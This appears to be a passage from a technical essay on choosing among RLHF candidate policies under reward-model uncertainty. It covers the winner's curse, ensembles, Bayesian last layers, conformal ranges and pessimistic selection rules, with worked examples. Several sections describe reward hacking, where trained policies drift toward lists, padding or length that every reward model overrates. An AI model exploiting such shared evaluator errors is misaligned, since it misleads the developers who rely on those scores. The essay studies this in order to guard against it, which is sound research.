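The ranking of B and C depends heavily on the prior. With a prior mean of 0.3, C would overtake B only if τ exceeded about 0.62. With τ at 0.2, a prior mean above about 0.56 would be enough, because B's score would then be ordinary and C's noisy score would shrink towards a higher value.

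Several readers of the same essay asked where such a prior should come from. One answer is to estimate it from the candidates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one population. The simplest version estimates τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the scores. For A, B and C, that gives 0.020 − 0.050, which is negative. Three candidates are too few for this method, so the developer would need records of earlier candidates whose true values people had measured reasonably accurately.

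The spread of the reward models may also be a poor measure of their error. If their errors were independent, averaging five models would divide σ by √5, and B would still lead C narrowly, with an estimate of 0.59 to C's 0.53. If the five models share an error, their spread understates the real uncertainty.

The least secure assumption is that errors average zero. Training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a heavily trained candidate's error is more likely to be positive. Shrinkage corrects for the luck in picking the maximum, but not for this tendency. C's true value could therefore be below 0.39.

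### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the variant called *regressional Goodhart*, the measure equals the true value plus noise, so choosing a high score partly means choosing high noise. Hu and Tang attribute the term to Manheim and Garrabrant (2018).

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate tends to disappoint because of regression to the mean. Gao and colleagues considered this a poor explanation for their overoptimisation curves, because regression to the mean makes gains smaller but doesn't reverse them.

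Hu and Tang consider a different problem with repeated decisions, in which a developer keeps replacing the incumbent with whichever candidate scores higher on a new set of test items. If every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same small amount, only noise can make one look better. Each replacement then lowers the true value, but the developer records it as a gain. Such replacements become more frequent as the developer tests more candidates per round, and rarer as each candidate is tested on more items.

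### Noise from a finite set of prompts

Sampling error alone can produce the winner's curse. Suppose ten equally good candidates have independent sampling errors, and scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then too high by about 0.07 on average with 500 prompts, and by about 0.015 with 10,000.

A developer can also remove this excess by scoring the winner again on fresh prompts. Because those prompts weren't used to choose the winner, the new score still has sampling error but is as likely to understate the model's average proxy score as to overstate it. If the developer instead rescores the top five and picks the highest again, the winning score will again tend to be too high, though by less.

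Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the problem for finished systems on the public leaderboards of 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result down because the full benchmark is larger than the samples and therefore less noisy. The estimated overstatement of the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks.

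On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%, which the method lowers by 0.9 points to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order the tasks can't determine. If those 13 were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be overstated by about 3 points. The estimate of 0.9 is probably lower partly because all entries attempt the same tasks. An overstatement of 0.9 points still matters for the ranking, since seven of the top score's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than that.

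The correction was checked by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. This supports using the method to correct for luck in the choice of tasks, but the check can't detect a scoring fault that affects every task.

Choosing among prompts for a fixed model raises the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran automatic prompt searches for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, then scored the shortlisted prompts on a separate set of questions. The top score exceeded a reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method.

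Part of that gap reflects real differences between prompts rather than luck. The reference is for a rule that spreads its choice across the whole shortlist and gives a prompt with 5 points higher accuracy only about 5% more weight, so it is close to the shortlist's plain average, which a truly better prompt should beat. In another comparison, which isolates the luck more clearly, Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on part of the questions and scored it on the rest. Over ten random splits, the result was 0.7 to 0.9 points below the top score on the full set. Even this difference may slightly exaggerate the curse, because choosing with fewer questions sometimes picks a worse prompt.

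The overstatement becomes much larger when a developer uses a small test set repeatedly. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own task instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection questions. In a pre-registered experiment with eight runs per setting, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on a 16-question selection set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

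Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, an existing tool that improves instructions automatically. They ran it with 16 validation questions on three tasks:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

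An inflated score doesn't always mean a worse choice. In longer GEPA runs on TREC, the held-out gain was about the same with 16, 64 or 256 validation questions, because smaller sets left more of the budget for trying new instructions. In Hu and Tang's own loops, however, the larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, raising the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

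They also compared two corrections. With 16 questions, shrinking each reported gain using noise estimates from the run's own records removed most of the average overstatement. Average errors in individual settings still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, because shrinkage based on differences between candidates can't detect an error they all share. Testing the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That is still as large as many real gains, so estimates from a small fresh set remain imprecise.

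These experiments used instructions and prompts to change a model's behavior without changing its weights, and the tasks had correct answers. The results show how luck and repeated testing inflate a score when the scoring is sound, and a reward model adds its own errors.

### Errors that fresh prompts leave in place

Suppose a reward model overrates some of ten equally good candidates and underrates others. If its average errors on the ten are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the winner's score will be about 0.15 too high on average, even with unlimited prompts. Rescoring the winner on fresh prompts doesn't help, because it shows the same overrated habits on them. Shrinkage can allow for this error only if σ includes it, so the calculation for A, B and C used the disagreement between reward models instead of the sampling error.

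Training a second reward model on new labels of the same kind may not help either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A treatment's dose ranges from 0 to 1, and its true benefit rises linearly until the dose reaches t₀, then falls linearly to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data on doses spread evenly over the whole range.

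If t₀ is 0.99 and the highest possible benefit is 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variation in the data. It predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. The line is accurate at almost every dose, but the optimiser picks the dose where it is most wrong. Splitting the data doesn't expose the mistake, because fitting the same kind of line to the other half gives the same slope and the same prediction.

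Two reward models trained on separate halves of the labels could both overrate a candidate whose answers are far too long.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another example from the same paper, a person's job prospects depend on their background and not on which of two towns they live in. Almost everyone in the data lives in town B, so it's hard to tell from the data whether background matters in both towns or only in B. Ridge regression, a method that discourages large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts that people with weaker backgrounds would do better in town A. The predicted gain from moving them there is about 0.2 times the strength of the background effect, but the real gain is zero. The model can represent the truth and predicts accurately on the data it has, yet a model fitted to a separate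 sample of similar size makes nearly the same mistake. A reward model may face the same ambiguity if a confident tone and a correct answer almost always occur together in its training data.

Bastani and colleagues also ran a realistic simulation, based on studies that used predicted employment to assign refugees to American cities. They built it so that no assignment could raise the overall employment rate, trained standard prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, and used each model to assign 1,000 more. The models predicted gains of around 60% from their own assignments, within the range of 22% to 75% estimated in the published studies. Retraining the models on resampled versions of the data reduced the false gain for some types of model, but not for the most stable one. The simulation shows that evaluating assignments with the predictions used to choose them can produce a large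 estimated benefit where there is none, though it doesn't show that the real assignments failed.

Each simulated refugee had only one recorded outcome, so estimates based on outcomes alone were unbiased but too noisy to be useful. A developer comparing a few finished models is better placed, because every candidate can answer the same prompts and people can judge the answers directly. Bastani and colleagues note that when there are only a few options and everyone gets the same one, averages of observed outcomes are unbiased and the usual corrections for the curse work. If the raters apply the standard the developer cares about, the same should hold for each candidate's average rating, leaving only sampling noise, which more labels can reduce.

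## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty

In the shrinkage calculation, candidate C fell behind B because C's score had a much larger σ, which came from the spread of five reward models' scores. That spread is one of several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. An estimate helps us choose a candidate only if it is large where the reward model is wrong, including on responses that a candidate has just learned to write.

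### Missing data and real disagreement

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because its training data contain too few similar responses, or because people disagree about which response is better. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, use the standard terms *epistemic uncertainty* for the first kind and *aleatoric uncertainty* for the second. Collecting more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data.

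Suppose five reward models each predict the probability that a person will prefer response y₁ to y₂. For one pair, all five predict 50%. For another, they predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average is 50% in both cases, so the average alone can't tell the pairs apart. But the variance of one person's choice (1 for y₁, 0 for y₂) splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_k(1-p_k) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_k$$

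Here pₖ is the prediction of reward model k and p̄ is the average prediction. The first term on the right is the disagreement among raters, and the second is the disagreement among reward models. The total is 0.25 for both pairs, made up of 0.25 + 0 for the first pair and 0.17 + 0.08 for the second.

Only the second term, epistemic uncertainty, should count against an unfamiliar candidate. If people split evenly over a joke and the reward models predict that split correctly, more labels won't change the estimate of its average quality, and penalising the candidate for the split would only discourage jokes. A predicted preference near 50% is therefore a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. In Gleave and Irving's comparisons of summaries, rater disagreement varied a lot from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

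### Ensembles

The most common estimate comes from training several reward models and seeing how far they disagree. Gleave and Irving start each one from the same pretrained language model, replace its final layer with random weights that output a score, and fine-tune the whole network on human comparisons. They also vary the data. For each reward model, every comparison has an equal chance of counting double or not at all. The uncertainty about a response is then the standard deviation of the K scores:

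$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

The reward models should give similar scores where the comparisons determine the score, and different scores where it depends on the random starting weights or on which comparisons a reward model happened to get.

Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the pretraining. They trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million to 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant dialogue.

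Reward models from the same pretraining run were much more alike than those from different runs. They tended to give high scores to one another's top choices, while reward models from other runs scored those choices significantly lower. This gap remained at the largest size. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will therefore tend to understate the uncertainty, but repeating the pretraining is expensive.

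Ensembles need less memory when their members share most of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers on top of a single copy of Gemma-2B-IT. The layers have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.34 GB instead of roughly 90 GB for ten separate models. The layers gave different scores to the same benchmark responses despite identical training.

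*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three scoring layers on a shared network with three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained against the two ensembles scored similarly under a gold reward model. This is a good result for training, but it doesn't show that the layers disagree on answers they score wrongly. If the shared network represents a careful answer and a merely confident one in almost the same way, each layer will give the two answers almost the same score.

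### Uncertainty in the last layer

A developer can also calculate the uncertainty of a single scoring layer directly. The network turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the last layer computes the score as r = θᵀz, a weighted sum with weights θ. The Bayesian approach keeps a whole distribution over θ instead of one best value. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out the calculation. It starts from a normal prior with variance 1/λ for each weight and finds the most probable θ given the comparisons. It then approximates the distribution around that value by a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where

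$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

In this formula, zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

Each comparison adds information only about the features on which its two responses differ. In an invented example, the embedding has two features, length and confident tone, with λ = 1 and every pᵢ equal to 0.5. The responses differ by one unit in length alone in 10,000 comparisons, and by one unit in tone alone in 12. The diagonal entries of H are then 2,501 for length and 4 for tone. One unit of length adds an uncertainty of 0.02 to the score, and one unit of tone adds 0.5. A candidate that has learned a new tone would get a wide margin of error because so few comparisons tested tone.

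Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, reach a similar formula through classical statistics and also allow for raters of differing reliability. Their model multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor that depends on the rater's background. With a large factor, the rater nearly always picks the higher-scoring response. With a factor of zero the choice is a coin toss, and a negative factor reverses it. The method fits the reward weights and the reliability factors in alternating steps, and the 95% confidence interval for a response's true score is

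$$\hat r(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{z^\top S\, z}{N}}$$

N is the number of comparisons and S/N is the estimated covariance of the fitted weights. S includes the added uncertainty from estimating the raters' reliability, which widens the interval.

In simulations, these intervals contained the true parameters 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. Their average length fell from 2.55 with 200 comparisons to 1.26 with 600. But the simulated data followed the assumed model exactly, with three known features, so the simulations tested only the formula, not its assumptions. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, more data shrinks the interval around a wrong value. In the dose example from Bastani and colleagues, a confidence interval of this kind would have had zero width around the badly wrong prediction at the maximum dose.

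### Quantile regression with conformal calibration

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, predict a range for the rating that a response would receive. Their reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and the method has four steps:

1. For each response, the model outputs K + 1 quantiles in increasing order. Quantile k is meant to lie above a fraction k/K of the ratings that such a response would get. Training uses an asymmetric loss. For the 90% quantile, a prediction one point too low costs 0.9 and a prediction one point too high costs 0.1, so the best prediction is the value with 90% of ratings below it. The median serves as the score.
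2. The quantiles mark off K neighbouring intervals. For each response in a held-out calibration set, the developer finds the smallest number m such that the shortest block of m neighbouring intervals contains the actual rating.
3. The developer sorts these numbers and takes the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, where N is the size of the calibration set and α is the acceptable error rate. With 999 responses and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest. Call it m̂.
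4. For a new response, the predicted range is the shortest block of m̂ neighbouring intervals, and its width is the measure of uncertainty.

The range contains the new response's rating whenever that response needs no more than m̂ intervals. Pan and colleagues prove that this has probability at least 1 − α if the new response and the calibration responses are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The number of intervals the new response needs is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900.

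A newly trained candidate can break this step. Its responses come from a different distribution, so their ranks need not be evenly spread. Suppose a candidate has learned to pad its answers, and on 40% of prompts the true rating falls below the predicted range. The range is then wrong at least 40% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Adding more responses of the old kind to the calibration set won't fix this. A weighted version of the method, which Pan and colleagues include among their baselines, gives more weight to calibration responses that resemble the new ones, but it only works if the calibration set contains such responses.

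The width of the range also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The range has to contain an individual rating, so it stays wide where raters disagree, however much data there is. It can be narrow for an unfamiliar response if the model extrapolates confidently.

On familiar data, narrower ranges go with smaller errors. Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges and measured how far the predicted scores were from the ratings. On HelpSteer, a set of rated assistant responses, the average error was 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the half that an ordinary ensemble was most certain about and 0.60 for a random half. But the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses. Pan and colleagues focus on such offline tests and acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make the ranges less reliable.

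### How well the estimates track real errors

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. They trained one reward model on the full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predicted probabilities as correct. They then relabeled part of the data with these probabilities, trained ensembles on the new labels, and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair of summaries with its error on that pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three reward models and peaked at 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, whose disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

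The ensembles' average predictions on the human data were nevertheless well calibrated, so when they predicted a preference with 80% confidence, they were right about 80% of the time. A developer may therefore not be able to tell which predictions are wrong, even when the predictions are well calibrated on average. The signal was also too weak to help choose training data. In another experiment, Gleave and Irving chose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each time taking the pair with the most disagreement out of 16. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

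Gleave and Irving suspect that their reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They also point out that they studied only summarisation, and their largest model had about 1.3 billion parameters. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the narrow task explains the poor result and that reward models would disagree more usefully on open-ended questions. Their evidence is a calibration plot, but calibration was already good in Gleave and Irving's experiments.

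*RewardUQ* tested newer models, namely Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It compared the Bayesian last layer with ensembles of scoring layers, ensembles of small sets of added weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that its predictions vary. A prediction counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. The main measure rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident mistakes.

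The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of scoring layers on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods, and both did much better when they started from a network already trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. All of these results come from RewardBench's fixed responses, not from responses generated by a policy trained against the reward model.

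Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries from a policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. So disagreement tends to grow as a policy moves away from its starting point. Averaging reward models also improved best-of-n selection of summaries. With the largest reward models, selecting with a single one gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Averaging five that differed in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may share some of their errors.

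### Errors that every reward model makes

Disagreement stays low when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against individual reward models and against the ensemble, then looked for output patterns that were rare in the labelled data. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the data. That share rose to roughly 50% in policies trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its reward models. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and increased copying from the source text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

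The paper's explanation is that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can move a policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the reward models share. The score from reward model j is rⱼ = q + eⱼ, where q is the true quality and eⱼ is the model's error. If we add any amount h(x, y) to the quality and subtract the same amount from every error, the scores don't change, and neither does the disagreement between them. The same scores could therefore mean that lists are better answers or that every reward model overrates lists. Telling these apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as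 trusted labels.

The same paper shows how misleading the disagreement can be. If the errors of J reward models have variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation c, then

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \sigma^2\left[c + \frac{1-c}{J}\right], \qquad \text{expected sample variance of the scores} = \sigma^2(1-c)$$

As c, the correlation between the reward models' errors, rises, the average score becomes less reliable while the scores move closer together. Candidate C's five scores have a standard deviation of 0.376. The standard error of their mean is 0.17 if the errors are independent, 0.41 if c is 0.5, and 0.77 if c is 0.8. The shrinkage calculation used 0.376 as the standard error, which amounts to assuming that c is about 0.44.

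Afrin and Shihab's measurements suggest a correlation of that order. In their audit, four automatic judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to c ≈ 0.56. But they measured the judges' errors against another reward model, and they prove that noise in the reference looks exactly like shared error, so the true correlation may be lower.

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. This evidence is indirect because none of the models was acting as a reward model. Still, it suggests that models from other developers may add less independent information than their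 number implies.

### From responses to a policy

The estimates so far concern single responses, but a developer choosing among finished policies needs the uncertainty of an average over many prompts. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward model's error on one response, and let ρ be the correlation between its errors on any two of the candidate's responses. The variance of the average error over n prompts adds up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs², then divides by n²:

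$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)\rho s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

This is the same formula as for several reward models, with prompts in place of models. The errors are correlated across prompts because a candidate's responses share patterns, including any that the reward model overrates.

With s = 0.5, the standard error of the candidate's average score is:

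| Number of prompts | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.158 |

A correlation of 0.1 between errors makes the standard error at 1,000 prompts ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. The estimate is then about as precise as one from ten prompts with independent errors. Adding more prompts barely reduces the standard error, because it can't fall below s√ρ, which is 0.158 here.

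It is safer to average each reward model's scores over all prompts first and then take the standard deviation of those averages. The result includes the full effect of any habit on which the reward models differ. A common mistake is to calculate the ensemble's uncertainty for each response and divide the typical value by √n, which assumes ρ = 0. The invented table of candidates uses the safer method. If C's scores came from 1,000 prompts with s = 0.5, independent errors would spread the five averages by only about 0.016. The observed spread of 0.376 would require a ρ of about 0.57, which suggests a habit that C shows on many prompts.

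With a Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty in a policy's average score can be calculated exactly from the uncertainty about the layer's weights. The score is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, so a policy's average score depends only on its average embedding z̄. The same uncertain weights apply to every prompt, so the calculation does not divide by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

### The difference from the incumbent

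The decision is whether to replace the incumbent, so the relevant uncertainty is in the candidate's lead over it. Subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's within each reward model removes that model's arbitrary constant, so the constants no longer affect the spread across models. For example, three reward models might score the incumbent at 1, 2 and 3, and the candidate at 1.4, 2.4 and 3.4. The candidate's scores have a standard deviation of 1, but its lead is 0.4 in all three models.

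Errors on the responses themselves can cancel too, if both policies share the habit behind them. When the average scores of the candidate and the incumbent have standard errors a and b and their errors have correlation c, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2c\,ab}$$

If both standard errors are 0.16, the difference has a standard error of 0.23 when the errors are independent and 0.07 when c = 0.9. For the Bayesian last layer, the corresponding formula is

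$$\sqrt{(\bar z_C - \bar z_0)^\top H^{-1} (\bar z_C - \bar z_0)}$$

where z̄₀ is the incumbent's average embedding. In the two-feature example, a candidate that differs from the incumbent by half a unit of length has an uncertainty of 0.01, and one that differs by half a unit of confident tone has an uncertainty of 0.25.

Some published methods leave out the correlation between the errors in two scores. To test whether answers from two language models differ in reward, Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different models. But the same fitted weights produce both scores, so their estimation errors are correlated. If two answers had identical embeddings, their scores would be equal whatever the weights were, yet this test would still give the difference a positive variance. For answers that are not independent, the paper gives a more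 cautious upper bound, which is valid but can be much too wide for similar policies.

C and B can be compared directly in the same way, by subtracting B's score from C's within each reward model. The differences are 0.40, 0.33, −0.25, 0.19 and −0.17, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Adding the candidates' separate variances would have given a standard deviation of 0.39. Even if the five reward models' errors were independent, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.13, which is larger than the mean difference.

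## Cautious rules for choosing a candidate

Candidate C leads B by 0.10 on average, but the standard error of that lead is at least 0.13, so the developer can't tell from the scores which is better. The developer still has to deploy one of the candidates or keep the incumbent. A selection rule specifies how much to penalize a candidate for uncertainty in its score.

### The rules and their choices

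Let m(π) be candidate π's mean lead over the incumbent across the reward models, and s(π) the standard deviation of those leads. The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the highest mean lead, which is C.

A more cautious developer can judge each candidate by the lowest score any reward model gives it. The lowest scores are 0.39 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.30 for C, so the developer would choose B.

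The lower-bound rule chooses the candidate with the largest value of

$$m(\pi) - \lambda\, s(\pi)$$

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

| λ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | C |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.32 | B |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.05 | B |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.43 | A |

C ranks first until λ reaches about 0.35, then B does until about 2.7, and then A does. Choosing A is hard to defend, because B's lowest score (0.47) is higher than A's highest (0.45). A ends up first because the standard deviation penalty grows with any disagreement among the reward models, even when they disagree only about how much better B is than A.

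The developer can add the incumbent to the comparison. Its lead over itself is exactly 0, so the developer replaces it only if some candidate's lower bound is above 0. With λ = 2, B's lower bound is well above 0. If C were the only candidate, the developer would keep the incumbent at the same λ.

### Choosing from a distribution over rankings

*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) argues that no single score per candidate suits every purpose. A developer may want the best chance of picking the top candidate, or the smallest average loss compared with it. The method therefore estimates a probability distribution over the candidates' true values. It draws many sets of values from this distribution, grades every possible ranking against each set by the developer's own criterion, and chooses the ranking with the best average grade.

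If the true values of A, B and C follow independent normal distributions with the means and standard deviations of the five reward models' scores, C has a 60% chance of being the best and a 23% chance of being the worst. B's chances are 39% and 2%. A developer who wants the best chance of picking the top candidate should choose C, and one who mainly wants to avoid the bottom one should choose B. To minimise the average loss, the developer should choose the candidate with the highest expected value, with no further penalty. That is C under these distributions, but B if the developer first shrinks the scores as in the earlier calculation.

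Yang and colleagues compared selection rules on a bandit problem (a choice between two options with unknown payoffs) and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Rankings were best when they used the same criterion they were graded on. Ranking by a lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or even by an upper bound.

These experiments rank finished policies, as the developer must, and their result is evidence against using a cautious rule by default. But the policies weren't language models, and the estimated distributions were accurate, with intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended in 200 trials per task. A reward model's error estimates are rarely that good on a newly trained candidate. The method also treats the candidates' values as independent, which is doubtful for related models scored by the same reward model.

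### The argument for the lower-bound rule

The argument for caution concerns the worst case and comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system must choose a policy from a fixed record of past decisions without trying anything new. A developer with a fixed set of human comparisons is in a similar position.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the danger to overestimation. If a rule picks the policy with the highest estimate, one badly inflated score can make it choose a bad policy. That rule may need data that are informative about every policy to guarantee a good choice, while a cautious rule can guarantee one with less informative data.

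Set the incumbent's true value to 0, and suppose that every candidate's true value V(π) lies within a known distance w(π) of its score m(π). Let π̂ be the candidate with the largest m(π) − w(π), and let π* be any rival. Then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; m(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; m(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*)-2w(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because the chosen candidate's score is too high by at most w(π̂). The second holds because π̂ has the largest lower bound, and the third because the rival's score is too low by at most w(π*). The chosen candidate therefore falls short of any rival by at most 2w(π*), however uncertain the other candidates are. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives the general version, which is that if no estimate exceeds the true value, the candidate with the highest estimate falls short of any rival by at most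 the amount by which the rival's estimate is too low.

If π̂ is instead the candidate with the highest mean, the same steps give only

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; m(\hat\pi)-w(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; m(\pi^*)-w(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*)-w(\pi^*)-w(\hat\pi)$$

The bound now includes the winner's own uncertainty. With w = 2s, the widths are 0.05 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.75 for C. The lower-bound rule guarantees a choice at most 0.10 worse than A, while the highest-mean rule chooses C and guarantees only that it is at most 0.80 worse than A.

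Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, compare two actions, one with a slightly higher estimated reward but a much less certain estimate. They consider the other action the more reasonable choice. For their own cautious training method, they prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization can end up much worse than a well-covered policy unless the data cover the whole class of policies.

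The guarantee is weak against a rival whose value is poorly known. The lower-bound rule could fall short of C by as much as 2 × 0.75 = 1.50. This leads to the main theoretical objection to caution, which is that worst-case regret alone gives no reason to prefer it. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that a wide range of rules, from cautious to optimistic, come close to the smallest possible worst-case regret.

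With two candidates, the one with the higher mean always has the smallest worst-case regret. If the developer chooses B, the worst case is that B is as bad and C is as good as their intervals allow, a loss of 1.45 − 0.42 = 1.03. If the developer chooses C, the worst case is the reverse, a loss of 0.78 − (−0.05) = 0.83. Both losses include the widths of both intervals, so they differ only because the means differ.

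The lower-bound rule instead protects the value the developer can count on. B is worth at least 0.42 if the bounds hold, while C could be slightly worse than the incumbent. Similarly, *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) accepts that caution may have no special role in offline optimisation generally, but finds it effective for guarantees relative to a chosen comparison policy. The case for caution is therefore strongest when falling below a well-understood alternative would be worse than missing an improvement.

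### What the bounds have to include

The proof assumes bounds that hold for every candidate at once, since the developer doesn't know in advance which one will win. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) obtains such bounds with a union bound, which adds up the probabilities that the individual bounds fail. To keep the total at 5% with N candidates, each interval may fail with probability of only 5%/N. If the errors are normal with known standard deviations, this requires the following penalties:

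| Number of candidates | λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 3.48 |

With three candidates, the rule still chooses B. If the developer adds seven poor candidates, λ rises to 2.81 and A overtakes B, even though the developer has learned nothing new about A or B. The union bound allows for the worst case in how the errors combine, so a developer who knows that sibling candidates share many errors can often justify a smaller λ.

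The widths must also cover errors that all the reward models share. Suppose all five score B 0.25 too high because of one of its habits. B's true value is then 0.35, below A's score of 0.42. Both rules still choose B, whose lower bound at λ = 2 (0.42) and worst-member score (0.47) are both above its true value.

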